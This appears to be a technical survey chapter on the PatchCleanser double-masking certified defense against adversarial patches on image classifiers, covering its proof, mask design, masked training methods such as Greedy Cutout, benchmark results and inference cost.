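### When the estimate of the patch size is wrong

The defender chooses *p*, the estimated patch size, before seeing any attack. If the true patch is smaller than the estimate, the guarantee still holds, because the threat model includes smaller patches. Overestimating lowers accuracy, but the number of masks can stay the same because only the stride and mask size change.

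Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of overestimating the patch size on ImageNet, using a true patch of 32 × 32 pixels. They increased the estimated area in steps to four times the true area, or 64 × 64 pixels. Clean accuracy barely changed, while certified robust accuracy fell gradually. At the largest estimate, the formulas give a stride of 27 pixels and a mask side of 90 pixels, so one mask hides 16.1% of the image and two hide up to 32.3%.

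An image loses its certificate if the classifier makes a mistake under any pair of masks. Double masking can often still return the right label for a clean image when a few masks cause mistakes, so clean accuracy falls less than certified accuracy.

The certification test depends on the masks, not the true patch size. A defender who prepares for a 64-pixel patch therefore certifies the same images whether the real patch measures 64 pixels or 32. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images with masks designed for 64 × 64 patches and 62.1% with masks designed for 32 × 32 patches. Even when the defender overestimates the patch size this much, double masking certifies far more images than PatchGuard did against a 2% patch.

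Much larger estimates of the patch size reduce accuracy more. When Xiang and colleagues designed the masks for 112 × 112 patches, over twelve times the area of the 32-pixel patch, clean accuracy was still above 80%, but they could certify only 20.5% of the images. For 192 × 192 patches, each mask measures 197 × 197 pixels and hides 77% of the picture. Clean accuracy drops to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

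PatchCleanser does worse against larger patches because its masks grow with the estimated patch size and hide more of the object. Lyu and colleagues argue instead that larger patches are more likely to escape its randomized masks. But a fixed formula determines the mask positions, and no patch up to the estimated size can escape them.

Underestimating the patch size is more serious because the masks no longer cover every position. Suppose the defender uses the 36 standard masks and the attacker's patch measures 33 × 33 pixels, one pixel wider and taller than expected. A patch that starts at pixel 32 on the horizontal axis ends at pixel 64. The first mask stops at pixel 63 and the second begins at pixel 33, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. The same happens at starting positions 65, 98 and 131. The vertical axis has the same gaps, so no mask hides the patch completely at 1,520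 of its 36,864 possible positions, about 4%.

The attacker chooses the position, so one gap is enough to void the guarantee. For a 48 × 48 patch, the gaps make up about two thirds of all positions, and a 65 × 65 patch does not fit under any of the masks. An attack through a gap may still fail, since the classifier might ignore a thin strip of visible patch, but this is not guaranteed. The certification test does not detect the gaps, because its result does not depend on the true patch size.

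An estimate of the patch's area is not enough, because a patch can have the expected area and still be too long. A 16 × 64 pixel strip has the same area as a 32 × 32 square, but a standard mask hides it only if their ends line up exactly along the strip's length, which happens at 6 of the strip's 161 positions on that axis. If the defender knows the strip's dimensions and orientation, applying the formulas to each axis gives 36 masks of 50 × 90 pixels that cover every position. If the shape is unknown, the defender has to combine mask sets for several shapes.

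## Double masking: the algorithm and its proof (2021–2022)

A covering mask set guarantees that at least one masked copy of an attacked image contains none of the attacker's pixels. Double masking, the algorithm at the center of PatchCleanser, recovers the label of such a copy without first locating the patch. It tests suspicious one-mask predictions by adding a second mask. If the first mask hides the patch, a second mask seldom changes the label, because the rest of the image is clean. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label will usually change.

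### The two rounds

The algorithm takes an image, a base classifier and a covering mask set.

1. It applies each mask to its own copy of the image and collects the one-mask predictions.
2. If they all agree, it returns that label. Most clean images leave the algorithm at this point, the unanimous exit.
3. Otherwise, it finds the most common label, which Xiang and colleagues call the majority even if it has fewer than half of the predictions. Every mask with a different prediction is a disagreer.
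4. For each disagreer, it keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in the set in turn. If all these two-mask predictions equal the disagreer's own one-mask prediction, it returns that label. This is the disagreer exit.
5. If every disagreer fails the test, it returns the majority label. This is the majority exit.

In pseudocode, with *f* as the base classifier and M as the mask set:

```
double_masking(x, f, M):
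    for each i in M:
        label[i] = f(x with mask i)
    if all labels are equal:
        return that label                     # unanimous exit
    majority = the most common label
    for each i in M with label[i] ≠ majority:
        if f(x with masks i and j) = label[i] for every j in M:
            return label[i]                   # disagreer exit
    return majority                           # majority exit
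```

The predictions form a square table with a row and a column for each mask. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the label predicted with masks *i* and *j* both applied. The order of the masks makes no difference, so the table is symmetric. Applying the same mask twice has no further effect, so the diagonal holds the one-mask predictions. The first round uses the diagonal, and the second uses the row of each disagreer. Xiang and colleagues' released code builds this table when evaluating a whole dataset. When processing images one at a time, it computes only the entries it needs and abandons a disagreer at the first two-mask prediction that differs.

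### Four masks and a dog

In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xiang and Mittal explain the method with a patched picture of a dog whose masked copies get the labels dog, cat and fox. The same three labels are enough for a small worked example. Suppose the picture is 224 × 224 pixels, the patch is at most 32 × 32, and the budget is two masks per axis. The covering rule gives four masks of 128 × 128 pixels, one in each corner: A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right). A real defense would use more and smaller masks.

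Assume that the base classifier recognizes the dog in the clean picture under every pair of masks.

| Clean picture | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| **B** | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| **C** | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| **D** | dog | dog | dog | dog |

The four labels on the diagonal agree, and the algorithm returns "dog" through the unanimous exit.

Now an attacker puts a patch in the top left corner, where only mask A hides it. Every copy with mask A applied is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean picture, so row A and column A still contain only "dog". The other nine cells hold six separate predictions, because the table is symmetric, and all six come from copies that show the patch. Assume the worst, that the attacker can choose each of these six labels freely. One plan is to make "cat" the majority and add "fox" as a distraction:

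| Patch in the top left corner | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| **B** | dog | cat | cat | fox |
| **C** | dog | cat | cat | fox |
| **D** | dog | fox | fox | fox |

The one-mask predictions are dog, cat, cat and fox. The majority is "cat", so the disagreers are A and D. Row D contains three foxes, but masks D and A together remove the patch and the label becomes "dog", so the algorithm rejects D. Row A contains only "dog", so the algorithm accepts A and returns "dog" through the disagreer exit. The result is the same whether it tests A or D first.

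The attacker can fill in the six predictions in 3⁶ = 729 ways, and the algorithm returns "dog" for all of them. It cannot return a wrong label through the disagreer exit, because each row crosses column A. It also cannot return a wrong majority label by default, because it would first test row A and accept its label.

A patch in the middle of the top edge, from column 96 to column 127, lies inside both A and B, so the attacker controls only the copies masked with only C, only D, or both C and D.

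| Patch at the top center | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| **B** | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| **C** | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| **D** | dog | dog | cat | fox |

"Dog" is the majority label, with two of the four one-mask predictions. The disagreers C and D both fail because their rows contain "dog" under A and B, so the algorithm returns "dog" through the majority exit. If the attacker changes D's label to "cat", dog and cat tie, and the algorithm may treat either as the majority. If it picks "dog", it takes the majority exit as before. If it picks "cat", A and B become the disagreers, and it accepts the first one it tests.

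### The theorem

*T*(*i*, *j*) is the base classifier's label for the clean image *x* under masks *i* and *j*, and *T*′(*i*, *j*) is its label for an attacked image *x*′ under the same masks. Two-mask correctness means that *T*(*i*, *j*) = *y* for every *i* and *j* in M, where *y* is the true label.

**Theorem.** If M is a covering mask set and the base classifier has two-mask correctness on *x*, then double masking returns *y* on every attacked image *x*′ in A(*x*).

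**Proof.** The images *x* and *x*′ differ only inside one patch position, and M contains a mask *k* that covers it. With *k* applied, the two images are identical, and they stay identical when any other mask is added. So for every *j* in M,

*T*′(*k*, *j*) = *T*(*k*, *j*) = *y*.

Row *k* of the attacked image's table therefore contains only *y*, and by symmetry so does column *k*. The algorithm always ends in one of three ways.

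*Unanimous exit.* All the one-mask predictions agree. One of them is *T*′(*k*, *k*) = *y*, so the label they agree on is *y*.

At the disagreer exit, the algorithm accepts a disagreer *d* with label *z*, so every entry in row *d* is *z*. That row includes *T*′(*d*, *k*), which lies in column *k* and equals *y*, so *z* = *y*.

*Majority exit.* Suppose the majority label were not *y*. Then *k*, whose one-mask prediction is *y*, would be a disagreer, and the algorithm would have tested it. Row *k* contains only *y*, so *k* would have passed and the algorithm would have left through the disagreer exit. Since it did not, the majority label is *y*. ∎

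Xiang and colleagues organize their proof differently, by whether the correct label is the majority label or a disagreer's label, but it also relies on the facts that a mask covering the patch always passes the second round and that a disagreer with a wrong label always fails it.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

The covering property guarantees that the mask *k* exists, and the proof needs *k* in both rounds. In the first round, *k* ensures one correct prediction. In the second, it identifies disagreers with wrong labels, so a defender cannot save time by using only some of the masks there.

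Two-mask correctness means that every entry in row *k* is the right label. For a patch at one known position, only that row has to be correct. The test covers the whole table because the attacker chooses the position, which determines the row. Recording which rows contain errors shows the defender where a patch could cause an error. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) uses such information about vulnerable locations to tighten guarantees for classifiers that return several labels per image.

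The proof does not require the default label to be the majority prediction. It would hold for any default label, provided that the algorithm tests every mask whose prediction differs from that label. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues describe the recovery rule with the prediction on the unmasked image as the default. The choice of default matters for images without two-mask correctness. When a few masks cover something important in a clean image, most one-mask predictions are usually still right, so the majority label is a sensible last resort.

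Like the proof for one-mask detection, this proof requires only that the base classifier *f* give identical images identical labels, so *f* need not be a neural network. A classifier with random steps at inference time would break the proof, because it could label the same masked image "dog" in the certification test and "cat" during an attack. *PatchCURE* (2023) states the same algorithm for the later layers of a network, with masks over intermediate features instead of pixels.

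The two images must also be identical outside the patch when the defender applies the masks, so the order of processing matters. For CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues enlarge each 32 × 32 picture to 224 × 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a neighborhood of old ones. They then apply masks designed for a 35 × 35 patch, and describe the threat as a 5 × 5 patch on the original picture. But if an attacker edits the small picture before it is enlarged, the interpolation spreads the change over a square about 55 pixels wide, and in some positions no mask covers the whole square. The certificates therefore hold for a patch on the enlarged picture. A defender who also wants to protect the small picture can mask it before enlarging it, because the enlargement then counts as part of the base classifier.

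### Certification and inference

The theorem also gives a test for finding out which images it protects:

```
certify(x, y, f, M, R):
    if M does not cover every patch position in R:
        return "not certified"
    for each i and j in M, including i = j:
        if f(x with masks i and j) ≠ y:
            return "not certified"
    return "certified"
```

With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, so the base classifier has to label 666 masked copies of the image correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses this test unchanged on photographs of German road signs.

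Certification and inference are separate procedures. Certification takes a clean image and its true label, and checks whether inference is guaranteed to return that label on every attacked version of the image. Inference takes any image, clean or attacked, and returns a label. On a clean image, it usually needs far fewer than 666 predictions, because it stops after 36 if the first round is unanimous. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant called challenger masking, which requires less computation in the second round and has the same certification condition.

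A researcher can run both procedures from one table of predictions per test image. The certification test checks that every entry equals the true label. The inference procedure reads the diagonal, and some rows if necessary, to find the defended classifier's prediction for the clean image. A script in Xiang and colleagues' repository does this and reports both certified robust accuracy and clean accuracy. Jacob and colleagues describe certification as serving only for evaluation.

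A deployed system cannot run the certification test on the images it receives, because it has no true label to compare with and the image may already carry a patch. Double masking therefore returns a label without indicating whether the theorem applied. MRCert and other later methods offer certificates for such images under further conditions.

### What a missing certificate means

Suppose the base classifier recognizes the dog under every pair of masks except A and D, which together hide so much of it that the label becomes "fox". The clean picture still gets the right answer, because the diagonal contains only "dog". But it has no certificate, and an attacker can exploit the error by placing a patch in the top left corner and turning every copy that shows it into a cat:

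| Patch in the top left corner, with an error under A and D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | dog | dog | dog | fox |
| **B** | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| **C** | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| **D** | fox | cat | cat | cat |

Only A's one-mask prediction disagrees with the majority, and it is correct. The algorithm rejects it because one of the two-mask predictions in A's row is "fox", and returns the majority label, "cat".

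The attack works only if some patch has this effect on the classifier. If the best patch makes the classifier label only the copy under mask D "cat", "dog" keeps the majority, mask D fails the second round, and the algorithm correctly answers "dog". If every patch at every position fails in a similar way, the picture is safe even though it has no certificate. Two-mask correctness is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

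The slack comes entirely from limits on what real patches can do to a particular classifier. Suppose a tester knows only a clean image's table of predictions, and row *i* contains an error. No mask is redundant in the PatchCleanser paper's grids, so some patch position is fully covered only by mask *i*. The attacker puts the patch there, using pixel values that differ from both the original pixels and the mask's fill value. Every one-mask copy except the one under *i* then differs from all masked copies of the clean image, so a classifier with the same clean table could give these copies any label. If the label under *i* alone is wrong, the classifier could give the other copies the same label, and the algorithm would return it because all the copies agree. If the label under *i* alone is right, the classifier could give all the other copies one wrong label. The algorithm would then reject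 *i* because of the error in its row and return the wrong majority label. So no test that uses only the clean table could safely certify more images for double masking with these masks.

An attack on an uncertified image can follow the same plan. In notes published with the code, Xiang and colleagues suggest finding a mask for which some two-mask prediction is wrong, placing the patch under that mask, and then optimizing the patch until the majority of one-mask predictions is wrong. They don't expect this to be very hard, because the patch usually still influences predictions on copies where it is visible.

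Their experiments with a weaker attack also suggest that few uncertified ImageNet images are safe. They used 1,000 images, with a vision transformer as the base classifier, and built patches against the undefended transformer without adapting the patches to double masking.

| ImageNet, 1,000 images | Undefended | Double masking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 100 attack steps at one location | 1.7% | 77.2% |
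| Correct after 200 attack steps at ten locations | 0% | 69.9% |
| Certified | 0% | 63.6% |

The defense failed to certify 36.4% of the images, and the stronger attack produced a wrong answer on 30.1%. So the defense mislabeled at least four out of five uncertified images, including those it gets wrong without any patch. At most 6.3% of all images could be safe without a certificate, and an attack aimed at the defense itself would probably reduce that share.

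The range is much wider for road signs. Saxena and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on 2,000 images, defending it against patches covering 2.4% of the picture. Double masking labelled 96.1% of the clean images correctly but certified only 4.8%. It still labelled 74.6% correctly when attacked with patches optimized against the undefended network, each placed at one random location. The share of images that no patch can break is therefore between 4.8% and 74.6%. Most of that range is probably due to the weakness of the attack, which did not use the errors in the table.

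Those errors occur because masks can hide the details that distinguish one sign from another. On a smaller network, Saxena and colleagues found that a single mask at the border of the picture produced about 3% errors, while any of the four central masks produced 50% to 59%. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate. Certified robust accuracy also varied greatly by class on ImageNet, where Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those of an Appenzeller, a dog breed.

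The classifier's errors on masked images can also make the defense wrong when nobody attacks. If mask A hides the dog's head and the classifier labels every copy with A applied "fox", row A contains only "fox". This row looks the same as one from a mask that has removed a patch, so the algorithm accepts A and returns "fox", although the other three one-mask predictions are right. Such errors lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy on the road signs by about three percentage points, from 99.2% without the defense. They also made double masking slightly less accurate than no defense under the patches that Saxena and colleagues tried (74.6% correct, compared with 76.6%).

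## Pairing double masking with large pretrained classifiers (2022–2023)

Double masking's guarantee holds for any base classifier, but the number of images it covers depends on how well the classifier recognizes partly hidden objects. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues tested three networks of different designs, starting from public weights trained for ImageNet. ResNetV2-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image layer by layer. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides the image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, as in PatchCensor. ResMLP also divides the image into blocks but combines them with fully connected layers.

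The main tests used 36 masks and images of 224 × 224 pixels from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart. For the two smaller datasets, Xiang and colleagues trained the networks for ten more passes through the training images. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy, in percent. The last column shows the earlier defense with the highest certified accuracy, which is BagCert on CIFAR-10 and PatchGuard on the other two datasets.

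| Dataset | Patch | ResNetV2-50 | ViT-B/16 | ResMLP | Best earlier defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 81.7 / 58.4 | 84.1 / 66.4 | 79.6 / 58.4 | 55.1 / 32.3 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 81.6 / 53.0 | 83.9 / 62.1 | 79.4 / 53.8 | 54.6 / 26.0 |
| ImageNet | 3% | 81.4 / 50.0 | 83.8 / 59.0 | 79.3 / 50.7 | 54.1 / 19.7 |
| ImageNette | 2% | 99.6 / 94.4 | 99.6 / 96.4 | 99.3 / 95.3 | 95.0 / 86.7 |
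| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 98.0 / 88.5 | 99.0 / 94.3 | 97.4 / 86.1 | 86.0 / 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 97.8 / 78.8 | 98.7 / 89.1 | 97.0 / 78.0 | 86.0 / 60.0 |

Without a defense, the transformer labels 84.8% of ImageNet images correctly. Double masking against a 2% patch lowers this to 83.9% and guarantees correct labels under attack for 62.1% of images. This certified accuracy is higher than PatchGuard's accuracy on clean images. The other two networks also lose less than a percentage point of clean accuracy.

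The transformer certifies a larger share of images on ImageNette (96.4%) than on ImageNet, even though ImageNette's photographs come from ImageNet. Most of the difference is probably due to the choice of classes. ImageNette has ten dissimilar classes, so a visible corner may be enough to identify an object, but not to identify a dog breed among ImageNet's thousand classes.

### Why a more accurate classifier may certify fewer images

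A better base classifier raises certified accuracy only if its additional correct answers stay correct under every pair of masks. Without a defense, ResNet is 2.1 points more accurate than ResMLP on ImageNet (82.3% against 80.2%), but its certified accuracy with double masking is 0.8 points lower for a 2% patch. The transformer is 2.5 points more accurate than ResNet without a defense, and its certified accuracy is 9.1 points higher. About 74% of the clean images that the defended transformer labels correctly are certified, compared with 68% for ResMLP and 65% for ResNet.

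Average accuracy on masked copies is a poor guide to certified accuracy, because certifying an image requires 666 correct predictions and even a small error rate matters. If a classifier had a 0.1% chance of error on each masked copy, independently of the others, it would certify only about half the images (0.999⁶⁶⁶ ≈ 0.51). Real errors tend to fall on the same images, since neighboring masks hide many of the same pixels, so more images are free of errors than if the errors were independent.

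The most extreme case is SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. With a ResNet that had no training on masked images, double masking labelled 96.6% of the clean digits correctly but certified only 0.9%. A mask can easily hide the stroke that distinguishes an 8 from a 3.

### Training on masked images

The usual remedy is Cutout, which blanks out randomly placed squares in each training image without changing its label. Xiang and colleagues used two squares of 128 × 128 pixels. A square fully inside the image hides 32.7% of it, four times as much as one of the 36 masks used against a 2% patch. The training images are therefore often harder to classify than the masked copies used in certification.

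The next table shows certified robust accuracy without and with Cutout. The patch covers 2% of the image for the first three datasets and 2.4% for the others. Flowers-102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and CIFAR-100 contains small images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset | ResNetV2-50 | ViT-B/16 | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |
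| ImageNette | 88.1% → 94.4% | 94.2% → 96.4% | 91.3% → 95.3% |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% → 84.8% | 96.3% → 98.0% | 60.3% → 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% → 53.6% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 32.6% → 50.6% |
| SVHN | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |

On CIFAR-10, Cutout doubled ResNet's certified accuracy and raised the defended network's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 97.8%. Clean accuracy probably rose because double masking less often accepts a disagreer whose predictions are consistently wrong. On ImageNet, the transformer gained only 2.7 points and ResMLP 0.7, which Xiang and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet. The transformer also needed Cutout less, since it already certified more ImageNet images without Cutout than ResNet did with it.

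Xiang and colleagues believe the transformer does best because transformers tolerate missing pixels well. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) gives the same reason for why transformers improved an earlier kind of certified defense. But the comparison with ResNet does not isolate the effect of attention, because the transformer is also much larger. ViT-B/16 has 86.6 million parameters and a standard ResNet-50 has 25.5 million, according to Zhou and colleagues in the CrossCert paper.

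### Greedy Cutout: searching for the worst masks

Random square masks often leave the object easy to recognize, so the classifier learns little from many training images about the cases that prevent certification. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore chose masks by their effect on the classifier. They had noticed that classifiers trained with random Cutout mislabelled some masked images even though important parts of the object were still visible. Better training might fix those errors, but it could do little for images in which the masks hid the whole object.

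For a training image *x* with label *y*, the ideal choice would be the pair of masks that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

(*i*\*, *j*\*) = arg max over *i*, *j* in M of −log *p*ᵧ(*x* with masks *i* and *j*)

Here *p*ᵧ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. With 36 masks, finding the worst pair of masks takes 666 inference passes each time a training image comes up. A greedy search finds the worst single mask, then the worst mask to add to it, which takes 36 + 35 = 71 passes. It may miss the worst pair, because two masks that do little harm alone can be harmful together.

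Saha and colleagues reduced the number to 26 by searching with masks of two sizes. For a 3% patch, nine masks of 100 × 100 pixels cover every position, and so do 36 masks of 69 × 69. The large masks start at pixels 0, 62 and 124 on each axis, and the small ones start every 31 pixels from 0 to 155. Four small masks therefore fit together to cover exactly the area of one large mask. The search, called Greedy Cutout, uses this as follows:

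1. Apply each of the nine large masks to the image and find the one with the highest loss.
2. Apply each of the four small masks within that area to the original image and keep the worst.
3. Leave this small mask in place, add each large mask in turn, and find the worst.
4. Add each of the four small masks within that area instead and keep the worst.

The result is two new training images, one with the two large masks the search found and one with the two small ones. The classifier trains on both. The 26 passes are needed only during training, and certification and inference are unchanged.

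With a 3% patch on ImageNet and 36 masks, Greedy Cutout raised certified accuracy for all three networks that Saha and colleagues tested. The third network is a small ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision transformers. Cells again show clean and certified accuracy in percent.

| Base classifier | Random Cutout | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 81.1 / 50.9 | 80.8 / 56.6 |
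| ViT-B/16 | 83.1 / 58.1 | 82.0 / 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.1 / 55.0 | 81.0 / 59.4 |

Greedy Cutout lowered the clean accuracy of the transformer and ConvNeXt by 1.1 points each and raised their certified accuracy by more than four points. Against a 1% patch, ConvNeXt certified 66.5% of images and the transformer 65.6%, so a convolutional network can match a transformer on masked images after suitable training. Greedy Cutout also makes small mask sets more useful. With it, the transformer needed only nine masks to certify 57.7% of images against a 3% patch, almost as many as it did with 36 masks and random Cutout.

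The gain comes from choosing harmful masks, not just from training with the defense's own masks. When Saha and colleagues drew random pairs from the defense's mask sets, the transformer certified 58.3%, compared with 58.1% for random Cutout. They also placed masks over the regions that Grad-CAM, a tool for explaining predictions, marked as most important, but ResNet then certified only 51.1%, compared with 56.6% for Greedy Cutout.

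Saha and colleagues expected exhaustive search to be close to optimal. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was slightly better than Greedy Cutout (85.1% against 84.3%), but for the transformer it was worse (89.5% against 92.0%). Perhaps the worst mask pairs hide so much of the object that the classifier has little left to learn from.

The size of the improvement on ImageNet depends on the baseline. Saha and colleagues certified 58.1% with the transformer and random Cutout, but the PatchCleanser paper had reported 59.0% for the same patch size. Greedy Cutout's gain is 3.3 points over that original figure instead of 4.2. For a 1% patch, the original 66.4% is higher than the transformer's result with Greedy Cutout. Zhou and colleagues followed the same training recipe for CrossCert and certified only 57.8% against a 2% patch, 4.3 points below the PatchCleanser paper's result. Differences between implementations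 can therefore be as large as the effect of Greedy Cutout on the transformer. Still, Greedy Cutout beat random Cutout in all of Saha and colleagues' matched comparisons, on five datasets, so the improvement is probably real.

Masked training matters even more for road signs, where double masking had certified only 4.8% of images with an ordinary ResNet-50. Saxena and colleagues retrained the network on images covered by random pairs of the defense's masks. For about half of the images, they drew one mask from the 16 central positions, where masks are most likely to hide a sign's symbol. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while the defended network's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. For a much smaller network with 0.73 million parameters, certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5%.

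Saxena and colleagues compared their method only with networks that had never trained on masked images. Their result is strong evidence that masked training helps on road signs, but not that their masks work better than ordinary Cutout, which produced a similar improvement on the SVHN digits.

### Pretraining and newer backbones

Many vision networks are pretrained, meaning they learn general features from a large dataset before adapting to a particular task. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in missing parts of images, which seems like good preparation for a defense that hides parts of them. *PatchCURE* tests double masking with a ViT-B/16 pretrained this way. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 82.5% and certified accuracy against a 2% patch was 61.1%. The original PatchCleanser transformer did slightly better, which *PatchCURE* attributes to its extra pretraining data from ImageNet-21k,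 a larger collection of photographs. The masked autoencoder used only the standard ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images, so its form of pretraining may have largely made up for having less data.

In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues compared three networks under a single round of masks, which is the condition for detecting a patch. The table shows each undefended network's accuracy and the share of images it labels correctly under every mask for a 16 × 16 patch.

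| Base classifier | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | German road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, masked autoencoder | 82.5% / 71.7% | 90.2% / 78.8% | 97.5% / 82.2% |
| Transformer, ordinary pretraining | 81.7% / 68.9% | 92.3% / 81.7% | 98.8% / 59.1% |
| ResNet | 80.4% / 61.1% | 88.8% / 62.9% | 97.9% / 42.8% |

On road signs, the masked autoencoder was the least accurate of the three without masks but by far the most accurate with them. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary transformer was more accurate both with and without masks. Masked pretraining therefore does not guarantee better results, and a defender would have to test each network on masked images from the intended task. For double masking, the second percentage in each cell is an upper limit.

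Later defenses have mostly kept the same base classifiers. For CertMask (2025), Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNetV2-50 and ViT-B/16 with Cutout and reported higher certified robustness with a different masking scheme. Zhou and colleagues still use a vision transformer in MRCert (October 2026) and describe it as the state of the art for many such defenses. There is little evidence about larger networks, although ViT-Large certified 47.7% in one of *PatchCURE*'s fast configurations, compared with 44.2% for the base-size transformer. Nobody appears to have published certified recovery results for double masking with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, or DINO, which learns from images without labels.

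The best ImageNet figures for double masking with an ordinary covering grid therefore still seem to date from 2023. Greedy Cutout reached 66.5% against a 1% patch with ConvNeXt, and 63.1% against a 2% patch with ViT-B/16. For a 3% patch, the slower greedy search with 71 passes raised ViT-B/16's result from 62.3% to 63.8%.

### Small objects and similar classes

Certification often fails when the object is small. Xiang and colleagues measured object size by counting the pixels inside ImageNet's annotated bounding boxes, and found that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. A 32 × 32 patch can cover a small object completely, and each mask used against such a patch hides four times the patch's area. If the whole object is hidden, the classifier can only guess from the background.

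Size does not explain all the variation between classes. Besides hamsters, the classes with 100% certified accuracy included African hunting dogs, rapeseed and an orchid called the yellow lady's slipper. "Screen" had the same 4% as the Appenzeller, or two of the 50 validation images in each class. Both closely resemble other ImageNet classes. The Appenzeller is one of several Swiss mountain dogs, and a screen is hard to tell from a monitor or a television. The classifier probably confuses many of these images even without masks.

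More masked training cannot remove every such failure. For example, two different speed-limit signs photographed against the same background cannot both be certified if some pair of masks hides every digit on each sign.

### Attack tests compared with certificates

Xiang and colleagues also ran their attack test on 1,000 images each from ImageNette and CIFAR-10. As on ImageNet, they used a weaker attack at one patch location and a stronger one at ten.

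On ImageNette, the defended classifier labelled 98.5% of images correctly under the weaker attack and 97.3% under the stronger one, while its certified accuracy was 95.4%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 96.4%, 93.7% and 90.2%. The stronger attack narrowed the gap between measured and certified accuracy from 3.1 to 1.9 points on ImageNette, from 6.2 to 3.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 13.6 to 6.3 on ImageNet.

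Attack tests can also miss most of an improvement. Against the patches that Saxena and colleagues tried on road signs, masked training raised the defended ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.1 points, from 74.6% to 85.7%, while certified accuracy rose by 55.2 points. The patches targeted the undefended network, so they rarely exploited the errors on masked copies that masked training removed.

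## Counting the inference passes (2022)

Inference passes account for nearly all of double masking's running time. With the standard set of 36 masks, the number of passes depends on how many first-round predictions disagree.

### Between 36 and 1,296 passes

A unanimous first round takes 36 passes, and each disagreer that the algorithm tests adds at most 36 more. The maximum is 35 disagreers, which occurs when all 36 labels are different and the algorithm has to treat one as the majority. The upper limit is therefore 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes.

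Many of these passes repeat earlier ones, because the table of two-mask predictions is symmetric and its diagonal holds the one-mask predictions. If the defense stores its predictions, it only needs the 36 one-mask predictions and the pairs that include at least one disagreer. For *d* disagreers, that makes

36 + 630 − (36 − *d*)(35 − *d*)/2

passes, which is never more than 666.

| Disagreers | Passes without reuse | Passes with stored predictions |
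|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 72 | 71 |
| 4 | 180 | 170 |
| 18 | 684 | 513 |
| 35 | 1,296 | 666 |

The inference code from the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group does not store predictions, but its count can never reach 1,296 because it abandons a disagreer at the first mismatch. Reaching 1,296 would take 35 disagreers with 35 different labels. The prediction with any two of them applied together can match only one of their labels, so many would fail early.

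A successful attack can cause few disagreements. At about 95% of the possible positions of a 32 × 32 patch, only one of the 36 masks hides it completely. If the classifier gives the other 35 masked copies the same wrong label, the mask that hides the patch is the only disagreer, and the defense needs 72 passes.

### Certification takes place offline

Certifying a labelled image takes a separate 666 passes, which the defender runs before deployment and again after retraining the classifier or changing the masks.

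At 666 passes per image, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images require 33.3 million passes. The Princeton group estimates that this takes 38 to 40 hours on one GPU for the vision transformer and 16 to 17 hours for either of the other two networks. The transformer averages about 4 ms per pass, partly because it processes 16 images at a time. The group's script computes every mask pair for every image, even after an error. Saxena and colleagues give a version that stops at the first wrong label, which saves time on images that fail.

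### Measured times

Xiang and colleagues timed the defenses on clean ImageNet images, one image at a time on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The certified figures are for a patch covering 2% of the image, and the double masking rows use the transformer.

| Classifier or defense | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | 16.7 ms | 84.8% | 0% |
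| BagCert | about 14 ms | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | 44.2 ms | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 4,740 ms | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Double masking, 4 masks | 78.8 ms | 82.7% | 44.3% |
| Double masking, 36 masks | 672.4 ms | 83.8% | 62.2% |

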